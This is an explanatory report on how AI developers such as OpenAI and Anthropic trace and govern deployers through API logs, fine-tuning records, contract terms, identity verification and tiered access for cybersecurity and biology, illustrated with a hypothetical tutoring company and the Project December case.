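# Tracing how deployers use API access and fine-tuning rights

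## The rights a deployer receives and the records they leave

Companies that train large AI models build some products on them and also sell access to other companies. A customer pays to send text to the model and get text back, and uses this to build a product such as a study aid, a search tool or a customer-service chat. When OpenAI (2020) announced its service for selling access to its GPT models, it listed the search company Algolia, the study site Quizlet and the forum Reddit among the first customers. Customers like these make many decisions that the seller may never see, such as who can use the product and what the model should refuse to help with.

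Those decisions are the customer's *discretion*. *Traceability* is the ability to establish who used which version of a model, and for what. A company that sells a capable model wants customers to build things it would never have thought of, but it also wants to be able to find out if one of those things is being used to run scams. Whether it can have both depends largely on practical details, such as which records exist and whose servers they are stored on.

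Up to four parties take part. The *developer* trained the model and grants access to it. The *deployer* builds a product or service on the model, and the *end user* is the person or program that uses the product. A *host*, usually a cloud company, may stand between developer and deployer, running the model on its own servers and selling access to it. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) lists similar parties but separates those who adapt a model from those who build applications on it. In practice, one company often does both.

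Each month, 200,000 pupils use a hypothetical tutoring company's app and send 3 million requests to a model that the company has adapted to its teaching style. When a pupil types a question about fractions, the app passes it to the company's server, which holds the pupil's login. The server adds the company's standing instructions (explain the method, don't hand over the answer, stick to schoolwork), the name of the model and an application programming interface (API) key, a secret string that identifies the paying account. It sends all of this to the developer through the API, the channel the deployer's software uses to send requests and receive answers. The answer returns to the server, which passes it to the pupil. The pupil has no direct contact with the developer.

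### What each right leaves behind

The tutoring company holds four rights, and each leaves its own trail.

The most basic right is to call the model. The company opens an account and receives a key, and every request it then makes adds a line to a log. The line typically records the time, the key, the model and the amount of text, and the log often retains the text itself for a while. The developer keeps this log unless the company bought access through a host. In that case the host keeps it, and some hosts do not share it with the developer.

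Deployers also configure the model with standing instructions. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an early version for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The deployer's code pasted each question under a few sample exchanges. In one, the chatbot declined a question about the 1996 US presidential election because it only answered questions about mathematics. The model might then follow the pattern and decline other off-topic questions. Because these instructions are sent with every request, the developer could in theory notice if a deployer turned its maths bot into a general one. OpenAI used to let deployers store reusable prompts on its platform, but it scheduled that feature to shut down on 30 November 2026 and told deployers to move the text into their own code, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retiring models and features. A developer that wants to know when the tutoring company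 changed its instructions now has to work it out from the request log, if it still has one.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on the deployer's own examples. It leaves the richest record of the four: a file of training examples, a record of the training job, and a new model ID, which the deployer must use to call the fine-tuned model. The developer or host holds all of this, though only the deployer knows where the examples came from. The right can also lapse. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from active customers after 6 January 2027, though existing fine-tuned models will run until their base models retire. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI models, instead extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*,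 a post on the company's blog). So Microsoft may well hold the training file behind a fine-tuned GPT-4o.

Finally, the deployer may pass access on to others. Every product does this indirectly, as when pupils reach the model through the tutoring app. Some companies, such as resellers, give their customers more or less direct use of the model. In both cases, the deployer holds the records: logins, customer contracts and the app's own logs.

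| Right | Record it leaves | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the model | Account, API key, request log | Developer or host |
| Configuring it | Standing instructions and their earlier versions | Deployer; a copy reaches the developer or host inside each request |
| Fine-tuning it | Training file, job record, new model ID | Developer or host; the deployer keeps the source data |
| Passing access on | End users' logins, customer contracts, product logs | Deployer |

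The developer's records are therefore thinnest at the point where most of the people come in.

### Who, what for, and which version

It helps to split traceability into three questions, because a developer can have a good answer to one and no answer to another.

The tutoring company has one API key, so all 3 million of its monthly requests appear in the developer's log as coming from a single customer. The average pupil sends 15 requests a month. Suppose 20 pupils, one in ten thousand, use the tutor for something forbidden at that same rate, producing 300 bad requests a month. The developer may well catch some of these from their text, but all 300 carry the same key as the other 2,999,700, so nobody can tell from the key alone whether they came from one person or 300. The developer also can't easily link requests that look harmless individually but would look bad as a series.

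A footnote in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says that the API's "user" may be the company building an application or the person using it, depending on context. The ambiguity matters because a developer that knows only which API key sent a request can act only on that key. In its guide to the checks it introduced with GPT-5, OpenAI warns that if an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels and continue after a warning, usually for seven days, the whole organisation loses access to that model. If requests from 20 of the tutoring company's pupils led to such a cutoff, all 200,000 pupils would lose their tutor. A deployer can partly avoid this by attaching to each request a safety identifier, which is a stable pseudonymous code for one end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these codes for products with individual users but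 does not require them.

The wording of a request only partly reveals its purpose. A question about why some fertilisers explode could be chemistry homework. The standing instructions help the developer by showing that the question probably came through a tutoring app, but they record what the deployer intended, and a pupil may intend something else. The deployer is better placed to judge because it can see which course the pupil is taking and what the pupil asked last week, though it may never have looked.

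Every request names a model, but the name may be either a fixed snapshot or an alias that can be pointed to a different model later. OpenAI's gpt-4-0125-preview was a particular snapshot, while gpt-4-turbo-preview was an alias for it. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the alias chat-latest points to the latest model available to paying ChatGPT subscribers, and OpenAI repoints it as that model changes. A deployer that logs only the alias can't later establish from its own records which model gave a pupil a bad answer in the spring. Identifying a fine-tuned model means identifying both the base model and the extra training. A change in the standing instructions can also alter the product's behaviour considerably without changing the model ID.

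### From approval before launch to monitoring after it

OpenAI first addressed these questions with a mandatory review, in place by September 2020, that every application had to pass before it went live. Reviewers asked how open-ended the application was, how the deployer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were. Open-endedness worried them most, because a product that lets anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt is easy to abuse. Nine months after the API launched, OpenAI counted more than 300 applications. It still reviewed all of them and required safety measures such as rate limits and user verification before production.

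Jason Rohrer, a game designer, opened the chat service Project December to the public in the summer of 2020. *The Jessica Simulation* (2021), a newspaper story by Jason Fagone, reports that the service ran on a GPT-3 login that a Twitter follower had sent Rohrer and that he wasn't supposed to have. Anyone could pay $5 to talk to ready-made characters such as "Samantha", or create their own by writing a short description and a sample line. Rohrer said in an interview for the podcast DevNews that one customer had made about 125 characters. Another, Joshua Barbeau, built a simulation of his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier, a use Rohrer said he had not expected. Decisions about how to use GPT-3 had passed from OpenAI to the login's owner, then to Rohrer, and then to his customers.

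The dispute came in 2021. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Rohrer asked OpenAI for a higher quota, and OpenAI set three conditions: he had to stop letting customers make characters, filter sensitive topics, and add a tool to monitor conversations for toxic language. Rohrer argued that judging whether text is safe takes a thorough understanding of language, and that only GPT-3, the system under suspicion, had anything like it. Gadgets 360 (2021) reported that he refused to add the monitoring and that OpenAI withdrew his access. On 1 September he posted the email announcing the withdrawal. Ten days later he claimed that OpenAI was searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any account that matched, which OpenAI did not confirm in that report.

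The Algorithmic Bridge blames OpenAI for letting the project go live and then shutting it down. That criticism is hard to reconcile with the borrowed login. If Fagone is right, the account record at launch led to someone other than Rohrer, and OpenAI would have had no application for the project to review. OpenAI could read the project's traffic, but only part of it, because customers could also pick characters that ran on GPT-2, an older model that OpenAI had made public. Rohrer ran GPT-2 on rented servers, so those conversations did not need to pass through OpenAI.

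A few months later Shevlane, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a theory of arrangements like OpenAI's. *Structured access* means offering people a controlled interaction with a model instead of a copy of it. They can use the model as a tool, but they don't get the file, which they could copy and alter. The developer then needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may do what with the model. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from getting around the use controls by retraining the model or building their own version. People can still fine-tune the model without holding the file, but the developer vets their changes.

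Shevlane argues that developers can't make a published model safe by leaving out the dangerous part, because people will know either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users couldn't generate any text until they found substitute code online, which gave them the complete chatbot. A developer that instead runs the model itself can set rules, watch for breaches and withdraw a capability.

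Shevlane grants that this gives developers a great deal of power, but replies that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules. He adds that publishing a model gives each person the freedom to use it but no say in how others do. That seems right about publication, but it is a weaker answer for someone in Rohrer's position, whose product depended on one company's judgement of what was safe. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), deployers who lose access today can appeal to OpenAI itself.

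OpenAI itself was by then moving away from the gate. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list for the API, though it still reviewed applications before they went live (OpenAI, 2021). It explained the following March that it had grown more confident of detecting misuse and responding to it. It had stopped hundreds of actors, and some of the misuse was of kinds it had not foreseen or had not expected to be so common. For example, its early risk assessments had focused less on spam for dubious medical products than on influence operations. That experience is a fair argument for monitoring, since reviewers mostly ask about abuses that somebody already expects. OpenAI had also capped the length of outputs to hinder disinformation, but a pilot study found that such caps had little effect on violations.

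From 25 October 2022, according to the changelog of OpenAI's usage policies, deployers no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application. An undated OpenAI registration form, whose terms match that change, let deployers launch at once if their application complied with the rules and sent end-user IDs for traceability. According to the same changelog, OpenAI dropped registration too on 9 November 2022 and turned to automated and manual monitoring.

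One of the four rights now requires approval again. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required prior review of any service that lets third parties reach its models directly, but not of applications that only build a model into their features. The tutoring company therefore needs no review. A site like Project December, where customers wrote the characters' instructions, would be much closer to requiring it, and the policy includes no test for deciding such a case.

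## What contracts allow deployers and what they oblige them to do

Since OpenAI stopped reviewing ordinary applications before launch, most of its rules for deployers are in a contract, which the deployer accepts when it opens an account or signs an order form. These contracts come in layers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the agreement for businesses that build on its Claude models, incorporates a usage policy (the list of forbidden and conditionally allowed uses), a list of supported countries, and extra terms for particular services. OpenAI's Services Agreement has a similar structure and ranks the layers in case they conflict, with the customer's order form first and the general policies last. A customer with enough bargaining power can therefore get a rule changed for itself alone.

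These terms change often. Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' tracking page, *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. OpenAI replaced its May 2025 agreement with one dated 1 January 2026, which ConductAtlas tracks in *OpenAI Business Terms*. The restrictions on use seem to have stayed the same. In April 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, approved a version of OpenAI's agreement that repeats them word for word.

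### Building, reselling and training

Both companies let customers put a model into a product and offer that product to their own customers. Neither agreement requires the customer to describe the product first. The enterprise terms of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, come closer to requiring this because they limit use to business purposes specified in the terms and the order form. An order form can therefore also serve as a record of what the customer said it would do.

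| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Building products for others | Permitted | Permitted |
| End users' conduct | Customer answers for all activity under its account | Same, and the clause names end users |
| Resale | Only with express approval | No reselling or leasing of account access, no trade in API keys |
| Training other models on outputs | Only with prior authorisation | No competing models, with two exceptions |
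| Owner of a fine-tuned model | Not stated | Not stated |
| Questions and audits | Customer must answer reasonable requests; audits of products for minors | No general duty to answer and no right to inspect |
| Suspension | On reasonable belief that the customer or any user broke the rules | When the customer breaks the rules, the law requires it or there is a security emergency |
| Ending the contract | Either side at any time, but Anthropic must give 30 days' notice | Mainly for a serious breach that the other side leaves unfixed for 30 days |

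Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids uses ranging from weapons and malware to fake reviews and erotic chat, and sets conditions on others. If a model's recommendation could affect someone's health, job, schooling or legal position, a qualified person must review it before anyone acts on it, and the person affected must know that AI was involved. In education, these conditions apply to ranking applicants, deciding that a pupil cheated, and marking exams that determine graduation (except multiple-choice ones), but not to explaining a topic. The tutoring company's app can therefore mark practice questions on fractions by itself, but a school can't act on the app's judgment that a pupil cheated until a qualified member of staff has reviewed it.

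OpenAI and Anthropic differ on when a deployer needs permission to train a model on outputs. Suppose the tutoring company wants to train a small model to sort pupils' questions by topic, using labels that the large model produced. OpenAI allows this without permission if the company doesn't share the small model, because one of the two exceptions to its training restriction covers models that classify data. The other covers fine-tuning on OpenAI's own service. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid only competing models, but its usage policy requires authorisation before a customer trains any AI model on outputs, so the company would need permission.

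Ownership of fine-tuned models gets little attention. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the training files a customer uploads remain the customer's content, but the clause does not specify who owns the resulting model. This probably matters less than it seems, because the model normally stays on the developer's or host's servers, where an owner could do little with it except call it, which the contract already allows. Responsibility is a more practical question, and at least one host addresses it. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use*, which cover a service for running and fine-tuning models, including other companies' models, disclaim all liability to the customer over the creation of fine-tuned models.

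### Rules for people who never signed

The pupils have no contract with the developer, so developers reach them through *flow-down clauses*, which oblige a deployer to impose the developer's rules on its own customers. Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer "will not, and will not permit End Users to" do anything on a list of prohibited acts. The list includes letting minors use the service without a parent's consent, so the tutoring company has to arrange that consent for 200,000 pupils. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) go further for synthetic voices, obliging a customer who offers them to require its end users to disclose that the speech is AI-generated and to get consent before copying anyone's voice.

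Anthropic instead addresses its usage policy to everyone who submits text to its models, including the end users of other companies' products. The policy may not bind a pupil who has never seen it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), discussing a different kind of policy in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, point out that US courts have generally been sceptical of linked terms that the user had no real notice of. But Anthropic doesn't need to sue a pupil, because its commercial terms make the tutoring company responsible for everything under its account, and Anthropic can suspend that account over what any user does.

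OpenAI's contract gives it the narrower option of asking the customer to suspend one end user's account, and of doing so itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. That works for accounts on OpenAI's own systems, but a pupil's login is on the tutoring company's server, so OpenAI can't suspend it without the company's help.

### Who decides and who finds out

Several clauses leave decisions to the deployer. Anthropic leaves customers to judge whether the model's answers suit their purpose and where a human should check them. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* makes the deployer responsible for safeguards against end users who upload abuse material or try to produce it. Anthropic's reason, given in its guidelines for organisations serving minors, is that these organisations know best how people will use their products.

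Fewer clauses give the developer information. The broadest requires Anthropic's customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and what they use the service for. Both companies require customers to report a compromised account. Anthropic also promises periodic audits of products that serve minors, but doesn't specify in its guidelines what an auditor may look at. The audits in OpenAI's agreement cover OpenAI's own security, and the customer may ask for a copy of the report once a year.

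Neither agreement contains a general duty to report misuse by end users. If the tutoring company catches a pupil writing phishing emails and closes the account, it doesn't have to tell anyone. This seems to be the largest gap in these contracts, because the deployer is often the first to know about misuse and sometimes the only one.

Customers who reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud must follow the host's policies as well as Anthropic's. Under Anthropic's terms, it normally gets no access to these customers' prompts and answers, but a group of its most capable models is an exception. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list last extended on 9 November 2026, prompts and answers for these models are stored for at least 30 days on every platform, and automated systems check them. A customer that upgrades from an older Claude model to Fable 5.2 through the same host therefore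 accepts different terms on who can see its traffic.

### Exceptions in writing

Developers also make exceptions to their rules for particular customers. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its use restrictions for government customers if it judges that the contract and the safeguards adequately address the potential harms. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives the example of foreign intelligence analysis for carefully selected agencies. According to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, this could include tracing human trafficking or covert influence campaigns. The best-known arguments about such terms concern contracts with the Pentagon.

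For other customers, an exception usually changes a safeguard without changing the rule. Anthropic's usage policy already permits security research on systems whose owner has agreed to it, but an automatic block may still stop the researcher's requests. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, where customers can apply to have blocks adjusted.

An exception can also reduce what the developer sees. Some business customers can, for a limited time, use the Fable models for their own internal applications under *zero data retention*, which means the provider does not store prompts and answers after responding. Deployers of certain products that run on Claude may, on terms agreed with Anthropic, extend this privacy right to their own business customers, who also take on the usual duties.

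Exceptions also help tracing, because a customer that wants one normally has to identify itself and explain what it plans to do. The developer may therefore know more about a vetted security firm than about an ordinary customer who clicked "I agree". But the developer can confirm a customer's stated purpose only from its later traffic.

### What the tutoring company can do

Anthropic's consumer products are closed to under-18s, but Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* named tutoring and test preparation as reasons to let businesses build for younger users. Under either developer's terms, the tutoring company can make at least these five decisions alone:

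- which subjects to teach and what to charge
- how to word the standing instructions, and when to change them
- which answers a teacher should check before a pupil sees them
- which mix of age checks, filters and monitoring to use, although Anthropic expects some safeguards
- whether to keep the model's answers and publish them, say as a workbook, since the customer owns the outputs

The company needs permission for two other activities: selling schools direct access to the model, such as an open chat window with no tutor built around it, and training its own tutoring model on the saved answers. For resale, Anthropic requires express approval, and OpenAI requires prior review of such services. For training, Anthropic's policy requires authorisation, while OpenAI's agreement forbids it if the new model competes with OpenAI's products. A general tutor arguably does, so the company would need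 an exception in its OpenAI order form.

Now suppose a large school group buys the tutor and resells it to smaller schools. It is reselling a finished product, and neither agreement says clearly whether this counts as reselling the model. A careful company would ask. It would also have to pass several rules down the chain:

- the developer's usage policy and list of supported countries
- with Claude, a notice at the start of each chat, or in the product itself, that the pupil is talking to an AI
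- with Claude, a warning that factual statements may be wrong and need checking
- with OpenAI, a parent's consent for each minor
- with Claude, human review and disclosure when a school uses the tutor in decisions about exams or cheating

The company would be wise to require resellers to report misuse and to keep records showing which school and pupil sent each request, although the developers don't prescribe either duty. Otherwise, it is responsible for requests from thousands of pupils it can't identify, and if Anthropic asks about one of them, it can only forward the question.

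A school could try to buy access directly from the developer, but Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* allow it to give access only to its own employees, and only for educational purposes, so the pupils would still need a product like the tutor.

### Licences for models anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can run the model on their own machines. A licence then replaces the service contract. The developer has no account to suspend and no request log, and the tutoring company could serve all 3 million monthly requests without the developer knowing the company exists.

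Many of these licences place few limits on how models are used. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in January 2026. Only 106 of the accompanying documents referred to a usage policy, while 307 of the models carried permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. These licences grant broad rights to use, change and redistribute the model without requiring the user to accept any terms first, so a separate list of forbidden uses is hard to reconcile with them. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither the model documents nor the licences mention it. Chae and colleagues doubt that courts would enforce such policies, and say developers often couldn't detect a breach. They want licences written specifically for AI models, with use restrictions included in the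 terms.

Meta already does something like this with its Llama models. The 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 incorporates a usage policy and requires anyone who offers a product containing the model to display "Built with Llama". A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model "must request a license from Meta". That requirement would not apply to the tutoring company, which has 200,000 pupils.

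Both clauses provide a little information without a log. The threshold requires the very largest companies to identify themselves, and the attribution rule requires a label that anyone, including Meta, can find. But the label appears only if the deployer complies, which became an issue when the company behind the coding tool Cursor built a model on Kimi, a downloadable Chinese model.

### Breaches that nobody sees

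That problem also affects models that can't be downloaded. A contract term can deter a dishonest deployer only if someone might notice the breach, and the chance of that varies widely between clauses. If the tutor starts producing erotic chat, the evidence is in the requests and answers that the developer or host handles. If it hides that it is an AI, anyone can open the app and check. But if a school lets it decide a cheating case and a teacher merely clicks "approve", the evidence stays inside the school.

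The ban on training with outputs has the same weakness. The company's server could copy each answer into a training file before passing it to the pupil, and the developer's log would look the same. Suppose the company would save $60,000 a year by training its own model this way, and that losing access to the developer's model would cost it $600,000. If it cares only about money, the ban deters it only when it thinks the chance of discovery is above one in ten. It may well think the chance is lower, because the breach leaves no mark in the log. Anthropic's right to ask questions helps somewhat, but Anthropic needs a reason to ask, and the answers come from the company, which would want to hide a breach.

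Most deployers are not that calculating, because they have lawyers, reputations to protect and larger customers who ask about compliance. But a developer that wants to know where its capabilities end up can't treat a signed promise as evidence that the deployer kept it.

Contracts also settle who pays for legal claims, even when nobody is monitoring the deployer. Suppose a family sues OpenAI over something a tutoring company's AI tutor told a child and wins $2 million. OpenAI's agreement makes the customer cover third-party claims related to the customer's application, and the usual liability cap, the previous twelve months' fees, does not apply. A company that paid OpenAI $120,000 last year could therefore owe the whole $2 million. This gives it a strong reason to monitor its pupils, whether or not OpenAI can see them, though OpenAI can recover only what the company is able to pay. OpenAI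 in turn promises to cover copyright claims against customers, but not if the customer or its end users switched off a relevant safety feature or had no right to use the fine-tuning files. Deployers therefore have a reason to record where their training examples came from.

Contracts also let the developer act quickly once it notices a problem. Anthropic can suspend access if it reasonably believes someone broke the rules, and it accepts no liability for the customer's lost profits. After a suspension, OpenAI may share information about the abusive content where reasonably necessary to protect others. The ban on transferring API keys would clearly apply to a case like Project December, which ran on a borrowed login, so OpenAI wouldn't have to argue about whether the chatbots were safe.

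A customer with enough bargaining power can have these powers removed from the contract. The federal version of OpenAI's agreement keeps every restriction on use but drops the customer's duty to cover claims against OpenAI and OpenAI's right to suspend access merely because the customer broke a policy. OpenAI can still suspend access if the law requires it or in a security emergency, which includes a credible risk of harm. For any other breach, OpenAI must use the government's disputes procedure and keep providing the service until that procedure ends.

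## Verifying customers and granting access in tiers

A contract binds whoever accepted it, so a developer needs to know who that was to enforce it. In the Project December case, the login led to someone other than the man running the service. Developers now check customers' identities more carefully, and have started to reserve their more capable or less restricted models for customers who pass stricter checks, an arrangement known as *tiered access*.

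### From a phone number to a company register

Suppose the tutoring company opens an account with OpenAI. It has to confirm a phone number before creating its first API key, but not later ones, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* It also adds a payment method, which ax Inc.'s guide for software developers, *OpenAI API Organization Authentication*, lists as a condition for the identity check that may follow. These steps establish little, because a phone number shows only that someone could receive a code, and the card may belong to a middleman. Russians often pay for Claude through intermediaries because Anthropic doesn't serve their country, according to Kommersant's Russian news report *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль* (2026).

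Identity documents are harder to fake. In April 2025 OpenAI began to require a government ID from organisations that wanted its advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Someone from the organisation photographs a passport or similar document and may also have to take a selfie for comparison with the photo on it. OpenAI and Anthropic both require the physical document and reject scans, screenshots and digital IDs.

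When OpenAI launched organisation verification, one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now allows each person to verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for someone to return under a new company name after a ban.

A passport identifies an employee, not the company that is the customer, so for some products OpenAI also asks for business records: the legal name, a current address, a tax or registration number if requested, and sometimes evidence that the person submitting them is authorised to act for the company. It may compare the answers with official registers and screen the company for legal and other risks. Anthropic introduced ID checks for some Claude users in April 2026, at first only for individuals. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* now also covers organisations, which must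 supply a name, address and registration number along with their representative's ID.

### Who owns the customer, and where it is

A company can be registered in one country and controlled from another. On 4 September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using its services, wherever they operate, if their ownership puts them under the control of a region it doesn't serve, such as China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives two main reasons: authoritarian governments can legally compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and the companies could use Claude to help train competing models.

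The rule includes any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. Suppose a Singapore holding company owns 60% of the tutoring company, and a Shenzhen company owns 70% of the holding company. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Shenzhen company 42% of the tutoring company, below the threshold. But the Shenzhen company controls the holding company, which controls the tutoring company, so Anthropic could still refuse the tutoring company under the broader wording about control.

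It is less clear how Anthropic would find out that a customer has a barred owner. Its list of what an organisation needs for verification doesn't mention shareholders. Anthropic could look up a registration number in a company register, but many registers don't show who ultimately owns a company through a chain of foreign holding companies. A customer that hides a barred owner breaches Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, but when a company's ownership is complicated, the rule may still depend mostly on the customer's honesty.

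Country is really several facts. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) summarises Anthropic's current rules, which exclude three groups:

- people who are physically in an unsupported region
- companies registered there, and their employees, even those working abroad
- companies in which people or organisations from such regions hold a controlling stake

These criteria do not include a person's citizenship. OpenAI also publishes a list of supported countries and warns that it may suspend customers who use its API, or offer access to it, anywhere else. Because the warning covers offering access, a deployer such as a tutoring company in London could lose its account for enrolling a school in an unlisted country.

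All of these facts can change after a customer signs up, for example when a company gets a new owner or staff move abroad. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* warns that the company occasionally asks existing users for ID and makes no exceptions. Anthropic may ask during what it calls routine integrity checks, or when a user tries to access certain capabilities. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, an analyst's commentary, notes that Anthropic hasn't specified which uses trigger a check, so a deployer can't easily predict when one will interrupt its work.

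### Fewer refusals for customers who prove more

Stricter checks on customers help with requests whose wording doesn't reveal their purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to find vulnerabilities in code, which someone may do to fix them or to exploit them. A developer that knows nothing about the sender has to give everyone the same answer, and a cautious answer hinders the people who defend computer systems.

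OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Identity verification was automated at first. OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to do more to prove that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has had two levels, Blue and Red, since 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

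The table shows what customers have to prove at each level as of early December 2026, including the levels for biology.

| OpenAI tier | What the customer must show | What it then gets | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API account | A phone number and a payment method | Generally available models | Standard safeguards apply |
| Verified organisation | A government ID, business records or both | Certain further models and features | Standard safeguards apply |
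| Daybreak Blue, individual | Identity, age of 18 or over, a paid plan and a hardware security key | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra; no use for customers |
| Daybreak Red, organisations only | Its security expertise, its planned defensive work and any verification OpenAI requests | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra too, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber; no use for customers |
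| Rosalind Discovery | A verified organisation, its research and its intended use | A biology model for everyday research | Stricter monitoring than in Research; no use for customers |
| Rosalind Research | The same, plus a further review | More capable biology models | No use for customers |

Customers can't get into the upper tiers just by paying. OpenAI states that neither a purchase nor a commercial agreement guarantees access to Daybreak. Customers can't avoid the review by going through a host either, since those who use Daybreak on Amazon's cloud still need OpenAI's approval.

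Even after approval, a customer's requests get the standard safeguards unless an administrator has turned on Daybreak for the particular staff or API project sending them. Each API project has its own key, and for newer models, each API request must also include a setting that names the tier. OpenAI should therefore be able to separate requests made under Daybreak's looser safeguards from the customer's other traffic, which gives it a better record than a single key for everything would.

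### A key that can't be copied

A customer's password can be stolen after they pass an identity check. OpenAI therefore announced that individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber would need a hardware-backed way of signing in from 1 September 2026, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported. OpenAI later gave existing members until 1 October.

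A hardware key is a small device that proves it is present at sign-in by using a secret that can't leave the device. When a member registers a key, the key sends signed information about its model, which lets OpenAI reject a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager. Someone who borrowed a member's password would also need the device. Members who stop meeting the requirement fall back to ordinary access and must verify their identity again before they can return.

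The rule covers individuals. Organisations follow a separate process, and their software normally calls the API with a key that anyone can copy. OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list, so someone who stole a key would also have to send requests from one of those addresses.

### Biology, and the ban on passing access on

Biology has the same problem as cybersecurity, because knowledge that helps researchers develop a vaccine may also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes an arrangement for selected institutions that already have service agreements. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and their planned work. The models may then give them more detailed answers about biology that could be misused, but still refuse anything associated with weapons. OpenAI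 also continues to monitor for abuse.

On 16 April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, with a fuller version of this review. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) sets out three conditions: the research must have a clear public benefit, the organisation must have its own controls against misuse, and only approved staff may use the model. The model was open only to US companies at first, and eligible organisations elsewhere could join from 11 September. Any authorised member of an organisation can apply, but a verified owner or administrator must accept the terms and authorise activation, according to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Vetted organisations that want only OpenAI's general models for biology can apply for a separate tier through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

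OpenAI monitors users in Rosalind's lower tier more closely than laboratories that pass the extra review, which also get a more capable model. It therefore seems to treat verification partly as a substitute for monitoring.

Customers in these tiers have more freedom in what they ask, but they may use Daybreak and Rosalind only for internal work and may not build them into products for others. If the tutoring company added a university course in virology, it couldn't run the course on GPT-Rosalind, however many documents it supplied. The restriction makes sense because OpenAI has vetted the company but knows nothing about the students, so the vetting would no longer provide assurance once the company passed the access on.

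A partner programme is the one exception in cybersecurity. It lets approved firms such as Cloudflare and Cisco build the capabilities into their own products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI then depends on those firms to know their customers.

### Passports in a contractor's files

Identity checks create sensitive records. Anthropic's contractor, Persona, collects and holds the IDs and selfies. Anthropic doesn't keep copies but can view the records through Persona's platform, for example when someone appeals. Some users worried that Anthropic would store their data and use it for other purposes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*.

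Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet legal and safety obligations. It also says it doesn't train models on the data and shares it only with its fraud-prevention contractors or where the law requires. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* also said that Persona must delete the data in line with limits set by Anthropic and the law. The current version drops that sentence, and neither version specifies a retention period, though Anthropic still says that it decides how long to keep the data.

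Keeping passports off the developer's servers limits the damage if someone breaks into them, but it moves the risk to the contractor, which may hold documents for several developers. A contributor to *Organization Verification Policy*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, says that OpenAI uses Persona too. Unlike a stolen API key, which a company can replace in minutes, a stolen photograph of an employee's face can't be replaced.

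### Legitimate users who fail the check

In October 2026, holders of Russian passports began reporting that Anthropic had banned them straight after they verified their identity. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. He paid for Claude and used it for work, and Anthropic had charged him for another month two days before it blocked him. Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar bans, and another user reported that his appeal had failed.

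These people used Claude directly and, as far as the reports show, were not deployers. Their cases are relevant to deployers because Anthropic verifies organisations through the same contractor and also asks for a representative's ID.

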